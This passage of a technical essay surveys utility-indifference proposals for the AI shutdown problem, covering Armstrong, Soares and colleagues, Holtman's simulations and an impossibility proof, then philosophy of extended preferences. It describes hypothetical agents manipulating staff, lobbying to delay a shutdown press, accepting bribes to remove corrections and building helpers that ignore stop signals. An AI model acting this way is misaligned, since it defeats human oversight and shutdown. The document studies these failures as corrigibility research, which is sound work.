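The obvious single function equals N in worlds without a press and S in worlds with one. This is an ordinary extended function, and it fails to leave the cue alone because one of the two cases usually offers more expected utility than the other.

Suppose there is an even chance that the staff will press the shutdown button. Normal work is worth 10 to the agent if they don't, and shutting down is worth c if they do. The agent can distract the staff, which lowers the chance of a press to 1/4 but also lowers the value of its normal work to 9. Leaving them alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½c, and distracting them is worth ¾ × 9 + ¼c, so the agent distracts them if c is below 7. It can instead provoke them, which raises the chance of a press to 3/4 with the same loss to its work, and it does so if c is above 11. Between 7 and 11 it does neither. If manipulation lowers the value of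 normal work by only 0.1, this range shrinks to between 9.7 and 10.1. If manipulation doesn't lower it at all, c must be exactly 10 for the agent to have no incentive to manipulate the staff.

Soares and colleagues prove both halves of this result in general. They consider setting c to the most utility the agent could get without a press, but that amount changes. An initially indifferent agent that wins a lottery gains a reason to prevent a press. After a loss, it has a reason to get the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might deliberately do harm to provoke someone into pressing it.

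### Armstrong's offset

Armstrong's solution is to give each history its own offset. Take an event that may or may not happen, and group together all worlds that share the same history up to that point. Within a group, let U₁ be the expected utility if the event happens and U₀ the expected utility if it does not. The new function v is

v(world) = u(world), if the event does not happen
v(world) = u(world) − U₁ + U₀, if it does

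If the event happens, the expected value of v is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as if it does not. In Armstrong's example, u is the same function whether or not the event happens. For a switch between two goals, Arbital gives the offset as the highest expected utility available under N minus the highest available under S. In the lamp factory, with green as the normal cue, the offset is 10 − 4 = 6 with the usual amount of wire, 20 − 8 = 12 with twice as much, and 5 − 2 = 3 with half as much.

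Armstrong recommends tying the event to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent cannot change or predict more exactly. If the agent learned that the event was certain, U₀ would be an average over worlds with a total probability of zero, so calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

Soares and colleagues test a version in which the agent acts once, sees whether anyone presses the button, and acts again. After a first action a, a press adds the correction

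f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]

The first term compensates the agent for the normal utility it loses, and the second cancels the utility it expects from S. The action's expected utility is then E[N | no press; a] whether or not a press comes, so the agent won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. After a press, f(a) is a constant, so the agent maximises S.

A serious side effect of the correction is that it removes the agent's reason to avoid disasters under S. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. One program stops the machinery when the button is pressed, and is worth 9.99 under N and 4 under S. The other is slightly quicker to write but ignores the button, and is worth 10 under N and −1,000 under S. The corrections are 5.99 and 1,010, so with or without a press the first program is worth 9.99 and the second 10,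 and the agent writes the second. The correction offsets any loss the agent causes under S, so the fourth requirement fails however small the saving and however large the disaster.

Arbital traces this fault to the minus sign in front of S. If the agent accounts for future recalculations of the offset, then before a press it acts as if N were its whole utility function. If it ignores them, it will disapprove of its own later versions, which will use different offsets.

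Soares and colleagues describe a second failure. A coin toss gives the agent 10 on heads and nothing on tails, so the toss is worth 5 if the agent just watches. But the agent can first build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The coin then lands heads in every world without a press, so E[N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm, as if the arm prevented tails. They compare this to "managing the news", a criticism of decision theories that favour actions for being evidence of good outcomes rather than for their effects.

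### Fixed weights and the asteroid

Another approach is to fix the weights of the two goals, whatever the actual chance of a press. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

0.75 × E[N | a and no press] + 0.25 × E[S | a and press]

Arbital shows that the agent can gain by changing the chance of a press, even though its inability to change the weights should remove that incentive. In the example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Let N be 1 if the Earth survives and 0 if it does not, and let S be 1 whenever the agent shuts down safely. If the press has no connection with the asteroid, the total is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.2575. If the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it exactly when the asteroid hits, there is no impact in any world without a press, and the total rises to 1. By its own calculation, the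 agent has reduced the chance of an impact to 25 per cent. The actual chance of an impact is still 99 per cent, and the chance of a press is now 99 per cent too.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a different rule, which treats the chance of a press as fixed but requires it to equal the actual chance given the chosen action. A simple version of this rule may have no solution. Suppose that S now depends on the asteroid too, so that a safe shutdown is worth 1 if the Earth survives and 0 if it does not. If the agent starts by treating the chance of a press as 10 per cent, pressing exactly when the asteroid hits is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and pressing exactly when it misses is worth only 0.1. The agent therefore plans to press when the asteroid hits, which makes the actual chance of a press 99 per cent. With the chance fixed at 99 per cent, that plan is worth 0.01 and the opposite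 plan is worth 0.99, so the agent switches, and the actual chance falls to 1 per cent. At 1 per cent the agent returns to the first plan, and the cycle repeats forever.

### Setting the button by intervention

Olah and Taylor's full proposal replaces "given a press" with "if something set the button to pressed". In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(press) means fixing the button's state from outside and cutting its links to its usual causes. With fixed weights, the agent maximises

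0.75 × E[N | do(a), do(no press)] + 0.25 × E[S | do(a), do(press)]

A commenter on *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proposes this fixed-weight form as a simpler alternative. It removes the incentive in the asteroid case because fixing the button's state from outside gives the agent no evidence about the asteroid, so the chance of an impact is 99 per cent in both terms. If S is again 1 after any safe shutdown, the total is 0.2575 whether or not the agent makes its commitment.

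This agent plans as if a coin it cannot influence will set the button, much like the foreman's coin that sets the lamp after the machine has made its batch. As in that example, the weights combine odds and relative scale. Unlike an agent with an offset, this one cares about S before any press, so it will give up something to get machinery that stops on command.

The drawback is that the agent plans for a world that may not exist. Suppose the staff press the button only when there is a fire, on one day in a hundred. Every press then comes with a fire, but do(press) leaves the chance of a fire at 1 per cent in the agent's calculation, so it prepares for shutdowns that almost never involve one. Arbital suggests that such an agent might misbehave because it gives the actual world a very low probability, or none. The commenter concedes that no utility function seems to represent this rule, because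 the agent's weights are not its actual probabilities. The rule therefore solves the asteroid problem by no longer maximising the expected utility of a single function.

### Bob walks to Tower Bridge

In 2025 a commenter on Raemon's *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important* argued that a simple payment solves the narrower problem of switching an agent's goal without giving it a reason to control the switch. In the example, Bob is walking across London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute before midnight that he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device pays him the difference between the expected walking times to the two places from where he is at that moment. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives £10.

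Bob can also take a middle route, which is a minute longer but passes near both places. Suppose any press will come 90 minutes before midnight. At that time he will be 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral on the direct route, or 21 minutes from each on the middle route.

| Route | No press | Press, without payment | Press, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | £70 | £60 | £70 |
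| Middle | £69 | £69 | £69 |

With the payment, Bob earns £70 by the direct route and £69 by the middle route in either case. The cathedral's distance cancels out because the payment covers whatever he loses by the longer walk. He therefore won't spend even a second preparing for a press, although he knows one may come and that preparing would then get him to the cathedral nine minutes earlier.

Without the payment, Bob has an ordinary extended function. If q is the chance of a press, the direct route is worth 70 − 10q and the middle route 69, so he prepares when q is above 10 per cent. More generally, suppose preparing adds d minutes to the walk to the bridge and saves g minutes on the walk to the cathedral, and that a pound earned at the cathedral counts s times as much as one earned at the bridge. Then he prepares when

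q × s × g > (1 − q) × d

If s is 5, a chance of just over 2 per cent is enough. But if Bob is unpaid and values the two kinds of pound equally, he loses £10 from a press on the direct route, so he would also give up as much as £10 to stop a press that was certain to come. On the middle route he would lose nothing from a press, so preparing for a change of goal also reduces his reason to resist it. The payment removes his motive both to prepare and to resist.

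### The payment as one fixed function

Although the device seems to change Bob's goal partway through his walk, a single rule written in advance can cover every case. Let B(x, t) and C(x, t) be the expected walking times to the bridge and the cathedral from place x at time t. For any complete history of the evening, Bob's utility is

minutes left when he reaches the bridge, if there was no press
minutes left when he reaches the cathedral + C(x, t) − B(x, t), if there was a press at place x and time t

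B and C can also take traffic as an argument. The function never changes, and it takes the whole history as input, including when and where the button was pressed, rather than just the final outcome and the button's final state.

The offset now depends on what happened before the press, so it is no longer one constant per cue value. After a press, x and t are fixed, so the offset is the same for all of Bob's remaining options and does not affect how he ranks them. Before a press, each route leads to a different offset, which is how the function keeps him indifferent.

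The method depends on accurate estimates. Suppose the table gives 30 minutes to the cathedral from a certain corner, but Bob knows a shortcut that takes 25. A press at that corner would earn him 90 − 25 + 10 = £75 instead of £70, so he would give up almost £5 to cause one. If the payment used Bob's own estimates rather than a fixed table, he would gain by distorting them before a press he expected, making the bridge seem close and the cathedral far away.

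### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a similar payment in a car factory that runs for 25 time steps. In each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, do nothing, or build 9 petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of step 6. A petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. The agent computes the best plan from a perfect model of the factory rather than learning, because Holtman wanted a small-scale picture of a superintelligent agent.

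Without a correction, the agent lobbies for a later press even when lobbying has little effect. If one round of lobbying delays the press by 0.2 steps, the agent lobbies once and gains an extra step of petrol production. If one round delays the press by 5 steps, it lobbies every fifth step and the press never happens. Holtman also varied the reward for electric cars after the press, with each round of lobbying worth 0.6 steps. The agent delayed the press at a reward of 1.5, hastened it at 2.5, and left it alone only at 2.

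Holtman's correction pays the agent, at the moment of the press,

V_N − V_S

V_N is the total discounted reward the agent could expect from that moment if it kept its normal reward function, and V_S is the total it could expect with the post-press function. Holtman compared the two agents at five levels of lobbying power, from 0.2 to 5 steps per round. At every level, the corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps, let the press happen, and then built electric cars.

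Like Bob, the corrected agent makes no preparations for the press. In one simulation, it could give up the third step's production to improve its electric line, and it did so if the line would then make 25 cars a step, but not 15 or 20. At 15 cars, the investment costs 20 in lost petrol income and earns an extra 5 in each of the 19 steps after the press, worth about 28 after discounting. An uncorrected agent that couldn't affect the date of the press would therefore invest. In another simulation, the corrected agent gave up all of step 6 to double its petrol production, although the press came before it could use the improvement.

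The corrected agent also let its electric line break down at step 10, although it could have prevented this at step 3 by building one car fewer. After the breakdown it made nothing. When it could build a second production line run by a helper, it was indifferent between a helper that obeyed a stop signal and one that ignored it. Holtman fixed both problems by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's expected reward under the post-press function fell below 5. With the penalty, the agent protected the electric line and built the obedient helper.

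Other simulations show how easily a small incentive can upset exact indifference. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced that step's car production by 1 per cent, but did one or the other when either raised production by 1 per cent. It also accepted a bribe of 6 petrol cars to remove its own correction, and then began lobbying. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, which raised the bribe needed to between 5,004 and 5,006 cars.

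The simulator also reproduced the failures of the correction by Soares and colleagues. Because the agent knew for certain when the press would come, the expected utility given no press was undefined, a problem Armstrong had warned about. When Holtman set the undefined value to zero, the agent lobbied. A version without the conditions about the press worked when lobbying was weak, but when lobbying was strong, the agent hastened the press to get an unintended bonus sooner. The bonus arose because this version recalculated the value of the agent's last action under both functions. Nine petrol cars are worth 18 before the press and −18 after it, so the agent received the difference of 36.

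Holtman then simulated the coin and the arm. At step 3 the agent could gamble that step's production for a chance at 20 cars. If it lost, it made no cars and the arm pressed the button.

| Chance of winning | No correction | Correction by Soares and colleagues | Holtman's correction and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 40% | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 50% | Declines | Gambles | Either |
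| 60% | Declines | Gambles | Gambles |
| 70% | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The uncorrected agent gambles only at better than even odds, because an early button press would deprive it of future petrol income. Holtman's agent considers only the cars at stake. It judges the odds correctly but gives no weight to the fact that a loss presses its button, so it can still break the third requirement. Holtman replies that a richer world would let the agent take the same gamble without building an arm, and that designers can make arms require more resources to build.

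Holtman claims that the repaired agent meets all five requirements, and a sixth about keeping the equipment it needs for a proper shutdown. But meeting several of these requirements depends on assumptions about the agent's surroundings or on physical safeguards, and he expects, but does not prove, that advanced agents will avoid building helpers they cannot stop. The second version of his paper reports a case in which an agent that meets all six requirements may still lobby "for other reasons".

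### Why indifference conflicts with betting

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent with consistent preferences can always meet two conditions that seem desirable. Let N be the agent's goal and P an event to which it should be indifferent.

- **Weak indifference:** if action A has a higher expected N than B given P, and also given not-P, the agent prefers A.
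- **Sane pure bets:** if A and B make P equally likely and A has a higher expected N overall, the agent prefers A.

The first condition stops the agent from giving up utility to change the chance of P. The second requires it to bet sensibly when its bets cannot affect P.

The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland that one of them must win. The agent sends a courier to one of the two countries with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist who urges the king there to surrender, so the country he visits has a 10 per cent chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

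| Courier goes to | Bet on | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Under the betting condition, the agent must prefer the second row to the first, because both give Northland the same chance and the second has the higher expected value. Under weak indifference, it must prefer the third row to the second, because the third is better by 0.1 whoever wins. For the same two reasons, it must prefer the fourth to the third and the first to the fourth, so its preferences run in a circle. The proof extends this to any goal that values at least two outcomes differently.

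The function proposed by Soares and colleagues satisfies weak indifference but fails the betting condition. It values each action by E[N | no press], so an agent using it would accept a bet that creates one paper clip if the button is not pressed and destroys a million paper clips if it is, however likely the press. A present-goal machine judges every future by N, so it meets the betting condition but fails weak indifference, because it will use resources to prevent a press.

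Holtman's agent also bets sensibly, because before the press it chooses like an agent that has its normal goal and knows the press is coming. But it stops being indifferent to the press whenever the press affects something its normal goal values. If it had already bet a million cars on there being no press, it would try to prevent one. The 1 per cent change in production is a small example of the same weakness.

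A commenter on the proof argues that the betting condition is undesirable. Suppose an AI could raise human intelligence either through careful studies or by releasing a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the chance of a press is almost zero in both cases and the virus works sooner, the betting condition favours the virus. This is a good reason not to impose the condition everywhere, but it does not refute the proof, which shows only that an agent cannot always satisfy both conditions.

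### Learning agents and a weighted sum

Some agents that learn from experience are indifferent to interruptions because of how they learn. Arbital summarises work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on two standard learning methods. Suppose a robot can use a short corridor or a long one. The short corridor earns it 10, but half the time someone stops it there and it earns nothing. The long corridor earns it 8, and nobody stops it. A Q-learner values each situation by the best action available there, so it still values the short corridor at 10 and keeps using it. A Sarsa learner averages what happens, so it values the short corridor at 5 and learns to avoid it. A small change to Sarsa that treats interruptions as a special case makes it behave like the Q-learner. These results cover agents that cannot examine or rewrite themselves, so they do not address whether an agent would keep its button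 working.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) instead rewards the agent for waiting for human approval. In each round the agent can act with its switch disabled, wait for a person's decision, or turn itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five terms. Waiting has the largest weight, followed by keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Waiting scores 1 and either alternative scores −1. With weights of 7 for waiting, 4 for truth, 3 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for a task worth between −1 and 1, failing to wait loses 14 and can gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 from the other three terms. The agent therefore always waits, and the task affects its choice only between options that are equally safe.

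Nayebi proves that this design meets four of the five requirements in a single round, and extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. If the agent has to learn the five terms, the bound on its chance of failure in a single round grows in proportion to its errors in learning and planning. Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent can replace its future rewards with a very high constant and where some catastrophes earn positive reward. However, his weighted sum assigns one number to each history of a single round, so a single function can produce deference if it rewards deference directly, though the resulting agent asks for permission every time.

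### Which switching behaviour a single function can copy

Holtman proves that before a press, the corrected agent makes the same choices as an agent that will always keep its normal goal, except for the effect of the penalty for neglecting its equipment. After a press, it makes the same choices as an agent with the post-press goal. The proof assumes that the agent succeeds in preserving its reward function and that its surroundings do not react to which function it has. A single function can therefore produce the same behaviour as a switching family whose planning follows a form of the cue-blind rule, even when the agent can influence the cue.

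The cue-blind rule can mean two things here. An agent can plan as if nobody will press the button, as it does with the function by Soares and colleagues, or it can expect the press but plan as if its goal will stay the same afterwards, as Holtman's agent does. The two behave differently only when something else depends on the press, such as a bet on whether it will happen.

The spare spool of wire shows how Holtman's payment copies cue-blind behaviour. A cue-blind machine keeps the spool for Tuesday, planning to make 6 clips, and then makes 3 staples under the red lamp. With U1's scale, a machine with Holtman's payment also keeps the spool and makes the staples. It foresees the 3 staples, but the payment for the change of colour adds 6 − 3 = 3, which brings the total to 6, more than the 5 clips it could make on Monday. The correction by Soares and colleagues gives no answer, because it requires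 the expected utility given a green Tuesday, which the machine knows is impossible.

The paid machine and the switching family can still behave differently when an action raises the calculated payment. In Holtman's simulation, the agent built a device that would sabotage electric car production if it detected the post-press reward function in the agent's core, and then lobbied for an earlier press. The real agent keeps its original function, which contains both goals, so it never triggers the device. But the device lowers the calculated value V_S and so raises the payment. Similarly, a machine that could make its staples calculation read 1 instead of 3 would receive 5 on Tuesday rather than 3, and would give up some wire to do so. A cue-blind switching family receives no payment, so it would give up no wire for this. Holtman's improved correction calculates both values with the agent's original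 function still in place, so the device would not detect the post-press function in either calculation.

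## Judging what would have happened under another cue

Suppose the lamp was green yesterday and the machine made 10 clips. An inspector asks about what would have happened if the lamp had been red. Everybody knows yesterday's colour and nobody can change it, so the question involves neither uncertainty about the colour nor influence over it. The inspector could be asking any of three questions.

The *forecast question* is what the machine would have made. Every model predicts batch B, because a machine under a red lamp makes the batch with the most staples. A cue-blind machine might answer "A" if it consulted its plans, but it would still have made B.

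The *comparison question* is whether a red day with batch B would have been better than yesterday. Yesterday is worth 10 under all three extended functions. The red day is worth 4 under U1, 20 under U2 and 10 under U3, so it is worse than yesterday under U1, better under U2 and equal under U3. With a switching family, a modeller can't answer the question without adding a rule, and the later-goal rule also requires a relative scale and offset.

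The *present-goal question* is how good the red day would have been by the goal the machine has now. Under the present-goal rule, a machine with a green lamp counts clips. Batch B contains no clips, so the red day is worth 0, compared with 10 for yesterday. A machine with an extended function has only one goal, so this question has the same answer as the comparison question. An inspector who looks up batch B in the green column of U1 will also find 0, but that is the value of a different day, on which the machine makes staples under a green lamp.

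The reply "worse" therefore fits both U1 and the present-goal rule. To separate them, the inspector can ask about the same day again after the lamp changes. If it turns red overnight, a U1 machine still ranks yesterday's 10 clips under green above 4 staples under red, so it repeats its answer. The present-goal machine now counts staples. Yesterday produced none and a red lamp would have brought 4, so it changes its answer to "better".

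The inspector can also distinguish them without waiting, by asking whether batch A or batch B would have been better if the lamp had been red. Every extended function that fits the machine's behaviour ranks B higher, because it ranks red-lamp worlds by their staples. A present-goal machine under a green lamp favours A, which has 10 clips. Both outcomes are in the red column, so the answer does not depend on the scale or the offset.

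Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* distinguishes the same two kinds of people. A person's *limited preferences* rank situations while her preferences stay fixed. Her *extended preferences* rank combinations of a situation and the preferences she has in it. A hedonist who loses her taste for fish and acquires one for steak has new limited preferences, but she still ranks every combination by the pleasure it brings. A U1 machine resembles her. Paul, a struggling artist, is more like the present-goal machine. On a scale from 0 to 1, he now rates his present life 0.8 and life as a successful banker with a banker's preferences 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate his new life 1.

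If we judge each life by the preferences Paul has in it, the change of career raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. If we judge both by his present preferences, it lowers his welfare to 0.3. Voorhoeve finds both methods flawed, because the first leaves out Paul's interest in which preferences he will have, and the second measures the banker's welfare by values he no longer holds. Like the later-goal rule, the first method requires comparing numbers from two separate scales.

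### Two routes from the lamp to the answer

A change in the lamp's colour can affect the machine's answers in two ways. The lamp sends a signal to the machine's sensor, and in a switching family that signal selects the goal. The colour is also a fact about the day, and an extended function gives that fact a value. Broome uses a semicolon to separate these two roles.

If the lamp had been red, both the goal route and the outcome route would have been affected, but an engineer can change them one at a time. To change only the goal route, she leaves the lamp green and feeds the sensor the signal for red. To change only the outcome route, she turns the lamp red and keeps feeding the sensor the signal for green. In each case she tells the machine what she has done, so it has no false beliefs about the lamp.

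The table gives the batch each machine would make and the value it places on the result when the inspector asks on an ordinary green day.

| What the engineer changes | Present-goal machine | U1 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, worth 10 | A, worth 10 |
| Only the signal to the sensor | B, worth 0 | A, worth 10 |
| Only the lamp | A, worth 10 | B, worth 4 |
| Both | B, worth 0 | B, worth 4 |

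Both machines make B in the last row, so the forecast question cannot distinguish them. The present-goal machine's loss of 10 comes entirely through the goal route, while the U1 machine's loss of 6 comes entirely through the outcome route. With U2, changing the lamp would bring a gain of 10 through the outcome route, and with U3 it would change the batch but not the value.

Some agents respond to both. Suppose the signal selects the machine's goal, and each goal also adds 3 points when the lamp has the matching colour. On a green day, the machine's 10 clips and the green lamp are together worth 13 points. If only the signal changed, the machine would make B under a green lamp, which is worth 3 points by its present goal. If only the lamp changed, it would make A under a red lamp, worth 10. If both changed, it would make B under a red lamp, worth 0. The goal route accounts for 10 of the 13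 points lost and the outcome route for 3. Paul seems to be like this, since his present values include a preference about which values he has.

The engineer's explanation matters because the signal is also evidence of the lamp's colour. A U1 machine that didn't know about the trick would believe the false signal and make B under a green lamp, an outcome it values at 0. It would rate A as better if it learned the truth, but a switching machine would not do so while the red signal continued. If the extended function took the sensor's signal as its argument instead of the lamp's colour, the U1 machine would make the same batch as the switching machine in every row.

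### The dispute over extended preferences

Economists have debated the comparison question as it applies to the wellbeing of different people. *Ordinalists* hold that we can learn about people's wellbeing only from their preferences, which seems to rule out comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. John Harsanyi, Serge-Christophe Kolm and Kenneth Arrow hoped to make such comparisons using preferences between whole lives, including the personal characteristics of the person living them. If everyone ranked these combinations of life and characteristics the same way, the shared ranking could serve as a common measure.

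In Broome's reconstruction, Harsanyi starts from the causes of preference. Let φ list everything that influences a person's preferences. Anyone subject to the same φ would have the same preferences, so one function u(x; φ) describes everybody's preferences. Harsanyi then includes everything in φ among the things to be ranked. If x stands for conditions of life and χ for personal characteristics, the new function is U(x, χ; φ), which is also the same for everybody. Harsanyi concludes that everybody has the same extended preferences.

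Broome accepts the function but rejects the conclusion. The function contains a separate ranking of lives for each value of φ, and people with different histories have different values of φ. So he still prefers an academic's life to a financial adviser's, and expects an adviser to rank the same two complete descriptions the other way.

The lamp machines show the same thing. Suppose we ask two present-goal machines, one under a green lamp and one under a red lamp, to rank "green lamp with batch A" against "red lamp with batch B". The machine under green compares 10 clips with none and prefers the first option, while the machine under red compares 4 staples with none and prefers the second. They disagree even though they run the same program and both options specify the lamp's colour. Two U1 machines would agree, but only because an engineer gave them the same ranking of pairs.

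Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi, and perhaps in Arrow. If I took on all of another person's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would remain, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for that person. The same holds for anybody else who imagines living it. If people prefer what would be better for them, they should all rank such lives alike. Broome accepts everything but the last step. He denies that extended preferences must follow wellbeing, even when people are rational and well informed, because the academic and the adviser can value different things without either making a mistake. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) concludes that ordinalism cannot allow comparisons between people, and counts this against ordinalism. Kolm (1995), in *The meaning of "fundamental preferences"*, still describes these preferences as comparable between people.

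Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that preferences about being someone else make sense. They consider Makena, who prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. The philosopher Matthew Adler had questioned what such a preference could be. Makena cannot sensibly rank a world in which Makena is identical to Laurence, because she knows that no such world is possible. Adler treats her attitude as a belief about who would be better off, but then it is no longer a preference.

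Greaves and Lederman answer with *centred worlds*, which are pairs of a possible world and an individual in it. Philosophers already use them for beliefs about oneself. In John Perry's example, a shopper knows that somebody in the supermarket is spilling sugar, but he straightens the sack in his trolley only when he realises that he is the one spilling it. His new belief is about his place in the world as well as what the world is like. Makena likewise prefers a world centred on Makena to a world centred on Laurence. She can have this preference without being unsure who she is, because people can coherently prefer what they know to be false, even though they cannot coherently believe it. For example, somebody who knows she will stay ill can still prefer to be well.

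This defence also covers a utility function extended to rank pairs of a world and a lamp colour. A machine with such a function can rank a yesterday in which the lamp was red above the actual one, even though it knows the lamp was green.

Greaves and Lederman nevertheless side with Broome against Harsanyi's conclusion. They adapt an example of Broome's in which Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Even if we add to each life the causes that would make a person value it, Olga still prefers the academic life and Neil still prefers the banker's. Adler rejects the premise that an extended preference is always a preference. Broome, Greaves and Lederman accept that premise but deny that including a cause among the objects of preference removes its influence. Harsanyi and Kolm need including the cause to remove its influence, so they have to deny that Olga and Neil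 would still rank complete lives by their different current values.

Greaves and Lederman also object to measuring wellbeing by extended preferences at all. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer their own life in world *w* to their own life in world *z*, but everyone would rather be Olga in *z* than Neil in *w*, and Neil in *z* than Olga in *w*. If wellbeing follows people's preferences about their own lives, and also every unanimous preference, then the ranking is circular, because Olga in *w* is better off than Olga in *z*, who is better off than Neil in *w*, who is better off than Neil in *z*, who is better off than Olga in *w*.

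One possible solution is to require rational people to adopt each person's own preferences when comparing two versions of that person's life. Extended functions for the lamp meet the corresponding condition, because they always rank red-lamp worlds by staples. The present-goal rule violates it, because a machine under a green lamp ranks red-lamp worlds by clips. Greaves and Lederman think the requirement would be hard to justify for people, and the idea of a switching family doesn't imply that machines must meet it.

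### Wants that lapse when their condition fails

An agent might also have no answer to the comparison question. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) summarises Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley's view that a desire relates a person to two propositions, its object and its condition. Somebody may want ice cream later, on the condition that she still feels like it. If she no longer feels like it, the desire is *cancelled* rather than satisfied or frustrated, like a bet on a match that never takes place.

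A machine could want staples on the condition that the lamp is red. This differs from wanting it to be true that if the lamp is red, there are staples. If we read this "if" as a material conditional, the statement is true whenever the lamp is not red. In that case the second desire is satisfied even if there are no staples, whereas the first does not apply.

| What happens | Staples wanted on the condition of red | "If red, then staples" wanted |
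|---|---|---|
| Red lamp, staples | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Red lamp, no staples | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| Green lamp, any batch | Cancelled | Satisfied |

Suppose the lamp is red and the staple cutter breaks, so the machine can make only clips. A machine that wants the conditional state of affairs can still get what it wants by turning the lamp green. For a machine with the conditional desire, turning the lamp green would only cancel the desire. Whether it should do so depends on whether a cancelled desire is better than a frustrated one, and a number for how much better or worse it is would serve the same purpose as a relative offset.

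A bare switching family looks like a pair of conditional desires, one for clips if the lamp is green and one for staples if it is red. Yesterday the lamp was green and the agent got 10 clips, which satisfied the desire for clips and cancelled the desire for staples. A red lamp and 4 staples would have done the reverse. McDaniel and Bradley's account therefore describes well an agent that ranks batches under each colour but has no view about which colour would have been better.

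They support the account with desires that seem to depend on their own persistence. Tom wants to eat, then loses the desire, but eats anyway to avoid offending his host. They think the meal did not satisfy his earlier desire, and that going to bed without eating would not have frustrated it. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, replies that "satisfied" can mean that what Tom wanted came true, or that his desire ended in the normal way, as hunger ends through eating and not through a pill that removes appetite. Tom's meal satisfies his desire in the first sense but not the second, because the desire had already ended. Shaw therefore sees no contradiction and no need for a category of cancelled desires.

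Shaw's reply weakens the argument from Tom's case, but it doesn't settle what a machine will do before its desire ends. Suppose the lamp is green and a machine wants clips tomorrow. If it wants them only while it has that desire, a red lamp would remove the desire without frustrating it, so the machine has no reason to keep the lamp green. If it wants them even if the desire ends, it follows the present-goal rule and will pay for a lock. An observer can tell these machines apart by offering the lock, whichever account of "satisfied" is right.

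### Whether an answer counts as behaviour

Nobody can let the machine choose what happened yesterday. On the strictest view of revealed preference, the comparison question has no subject matter if the machine can never affect the lamp. Greaves and Lederman reject this view for the ordinary notion of preference, citing Arrow's example of a sick person who would prefer to be well but can do nothing about it. Baccelli (2015) says in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that economists have their own reason to reject it.

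Baccelli begins with the husband who may bet on his wife's operation. As with bets on the lamp, a man with different beliefs and utilities could place the same bets. If his wife's death would make money worthless to him, he bets as if her death were impossible. Similarly, a lamp machine that valued all batches equally under a red lamp would choose as if the lamp could never be red.

Karni and Schmeidler use hypothetical lotteries to separate an agent's utilities from its beliefs. Each lottery gives the probability of every combination of state and prize, so the agent can rank the lotteries without using its own beliefs about how likely each state is. These rankings give the utilities. The theorist can then infer the beliefs from the agent's ordinary choices, which depend on both.

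For the lamp, an engineer could describe a red lamp with batch B for certain, and ask what chance of "green lamp with A", with "green lamp with B" otherwise, would be equally good. A U1 machine answers 40 per cent, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. A U3 machine answers 100 per cent. She then asks the same question about a red lamp with batch A. The U1 machine answers 0 per cent and the U3 machine 60 per cent. If U(A, red) and U(B, red) are the two values that these answers imply, then

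o = U(A, red)
s = [U(B, red) − U(A, red)] / 4

This gives U1 an offset of 0 and U3 an offset of 6, both with a scale of 1. A U2 machine values a red lamp with B at 20, more than any outcome in the green lottery, so the engineer instead compares a certain green outcome with a lottery that includes the red one. The machine is indifferent between a green lamp with A and an even chance of a red lamp with B or a green lamp with B.

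Baccelli divides comparisons of hypothetical lotteries into three kinds. If both lotteries give red the chance that the machine actually assigns to it, the comparison is an ordinary choice. If both give red some other chance, it is a counterfactual choice, the one the machine would make if it had that belief. If they give red different chances, it is what he calls an impossible choice, since an agent with no influence on the lamp never chooses between being certain of red and being certain of green. The engineer's questions must be of this last kind, because the offset cancels whenever both lotteries give red the same chance. If the machine had an arm that reached the switch, her questions would become ordinary choices.

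Baccelli concludes that when utility depends on the state and the agent cannot influence the state, any complete method of finding beliefs needs preferences that go beyond choices. His case is strongest for the husband whose bets exactly match another man's, and less conclusive when bets reveal that utility varies with the state. As an example of the second case, he describes an agent whose utility for a sum x is x, −x, √x or −√x in four different states, respectively, and argues that these preferences have too little in common for bets across states to reveal beliefs. He presents this as a likely limit, not a theorem. Tsakas's later proxy method uses real bets but leaves the offset unknown.

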